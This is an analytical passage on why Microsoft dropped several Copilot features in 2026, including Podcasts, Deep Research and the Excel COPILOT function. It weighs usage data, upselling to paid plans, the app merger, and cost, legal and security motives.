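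Millward (2026), in *Microsoft Q1 Earnings*, reported that on its latest earnings call, on 28 October, Microsoft gave no new Copilot user numbers but said daily users were up nearly 50% from the previous quarter and more than fivefold from a year earlier. Without a starting number, those rates can't be converted into a number of users. Paid Microsoft 365 seats had meanwhile reached 470 million, according to Redmond (2026), in *Microsoft Cloud Powers FY27 Q1 Results*, so calculating Copilot's current share would also require a new count of Copilot seats.

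### Why these figures don't show how popular a feature was

All of these figures measure whole products, not individual features. The most widely quoted ones count employees with a paid Copilot licence, but five of the six features were in the consumer app, so these counts are almost no guide to how many people at home made podcasts.

Sensor Tower's estimate of 38.5 million monthly users is for the right app, but it doesn't show how many of them made podcasts. The number would be 385,000 if 1% did and 3.85 million if 10% did. Microsoft could have considered either number too low for a feature it had to maintain, and both are compatible with everything it has published.

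In late 2025, Microsoft published a study of more than 37.5 million anonymised consumer chats, according to Thurrott's *Microsoft AI Releases Its First-Ever Copilot Usage Study*. The findings that Thurrott reported were about what people discussed, with health ranked first, and included no usage figures for individual features.

The remaining evidence is indirect. Microsoft wrote that "some customers" had used Podcasts, which is true of any feature with more than a few users. OpenAI began closing its own group chats in July, so the feature may have done poorly in more than one app. Menard, a trainer, admitted to being "in the minority" in loving the Excel function, but that is one person's impression. Together with Andreou's memo, this evidence makes low use a plausible explanation for several of the cuts and the most likely one for Podcasts, though low use is itself still an inference.

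Lack of demand is a poor explanation for why Microsoft discontinued Deep Research. The company kept a very similar tool and made it a selling point of a more expensive plan, which would be odd if people didn't want it.

### Whether Microsoft was pushing people towards paid plans

Sean Endicott offered another explanation in Windows Central, arguing that Microsoft was turning free Copilot into a demonstration of its paid plans. He had covered several similar changes the same week. Microsoft had begun to require a business account for Whiteboard, its drawing and brainstorming app, and a Copilot licence for help preparing for meetings in Outlook.

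Reports of the memo offer some support for this. PYMNTS, citing The Information, wrote that Microsoft wanted the changes to persuade Copilot customers to pay for add-ons in the merged app. Microsoft also suggested a paid plan to people who reached the tighter limits on free chat.

The theory fits Deep Research best, because people who want to keep making long reports in Copilot have to buy Premium. It partly fits Labs, since Frontier requires a subscription. But Microsoft removed Podcasts for paying customers too, and no subscription restores Group Chat or Mico in voice chat. Andreou's wish to concentrate on work better explains those three removals. They might still save money that Microsoft could spend on paid features, but Microsoft has not said so.

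### Whether the Excel removal was part of the merger

Because Microsoft announced the merger and the end of the COPILOT function on the same day, some reporters connected the two. TechRadar called the removal part of Microsoft's "wide-ranging overhauls" of Copilot. Windows Central mentioned the merged app in its commentary on the function and wrote that Microsoft might be "reining in Copilot a bit".

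Microsoft itself made no such connection. It did not mention the merger in its Excel notice, or the Excel function in its notice to administrators about the merger (Microsoft, 2026). GeekWire and Herrera also left the function out of their lists of features the merger would remove. The merger did not require the function's removal, because the function was in neither Copilot app.

Excel's own history offers a better explanation. Microsoft had been reducing the number of ways to use Copilot in Excel for nine months:

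- **November 2025.** Microsoft announced the end of App Skills, a Copilot menu option for making charts, writing formulas and changing data through plain-language requests. In Microsoft's *App Skills in Excel will be retired* (2025), it said it was moving these abilities into Agent Mode, in which Copilot carries out tasks in the workbook. The removal was due to run from December to February.
- **February 2026.** Microsoft cancelled a planned feature that would have let people type an equals sign in a cell and describe the formula they wanted. It said Agent Mode could already do this, according to the change log in cloudscout.one's *Generate a formula with Copilot from the grid upon “=”* (2025).
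- **April 2026.** In Microsoft's *Copilot entry point changes in Excel* (2026), the company said it would remove some of the Copilot buttons that appeared when people selected a cell or right-clicked. It made the side pane the main place to use Copilot.

The COPILOT function was another way to send Copilot a request without opening the pane, so its removal follows the pattern. Microsoft's reasoning was also similar each time. Windows Report's *Microsoft is Removing Excel Copilot App Skills After User Feedback* said customers had found the multiple access points confusing. According to the same article, Microsoft removed App Skills before Agent Mode could do everything App Skills did. Agent Mode still lacked Python analysis and deeper kinds of text analysis. Microsoft similarly sent users of the COPILOT function to a pane that couldn't keep labels up to date.

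The timing of the function's longest delay also fits. About two weeks after cancelling the equals-sign feature, Microsoft postponed the function to December, though its later work on web search suggests it had not yet decided to drop the function. Andreou told Herrera in June that a roadmap of six to twelve months "doesn't really exist in the way it used to", and a feature due half a year later was vulnerable to a change of plan.

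The Excel clean-up began four months before Andreou took over Copilot, so it can't have started as part of the merger Andreou led. Both projects broadly aimed to give people fewer versions of Copilot to choose from, and managers may have discussed them together. The evidence still suggests that Microsoft made two separate decisions and announced them on the same day.

### Office Watch's guesses about the Excel function

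Office Watch called Microsoft's talk of streamlining "a lame excuse" and quoted the company as having "decided not to move forward" with the function. That wording doesn't explain the decision, because Microsoft used the same sentence when it cancelled on 5 August an unrelated improvement to Copilot's web searches in Excel (Microsoft roadmap entry, *Complex web search with Copilot in Excel*, 2026).

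Office Watch then suggested cost, legal risk and security as possible motives, and was clear that all three were guesses.

Cost is the most plausible reason. Under the ten-minute limit alone, a single user could make 600 calls an hour, many of them rerun automatically after an edit. The side pane, by contrast, calls the model only when a person sends a request.

However, the function used a small, cheap model and was open only to preview users. Microsoft already charged for Cowork by usage, so it could have charged heavy users of the function the same way. Cost is therefore a better reason for not releasing the function to every customer than for ending the preview.

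**Legal risk** is harder to assess. Office Watch thought Microsoft might fear lawsuits or bad publicity over the function's errors. But it also noted that Microsoft has kept Copilot in Word, PowerPoint and Outlook, where it can insert false statements too, and that Microsoft could have added a disclaimer to the function like the one Excel shows with stock and currency data.

**Security** has the least support as an explanation. Office Watch suggested that attackers might use hacked COPILOT calls to get into a computer, but accepted that the danger might be only theoretical. A formula carries one risk that a chat doesn't, because it can arrive in a workbook that somebody else wrote. But the function could only return results to cells, while the side pane that Microsoft kept can edit the workbook. There is no known report of an attack through the function.
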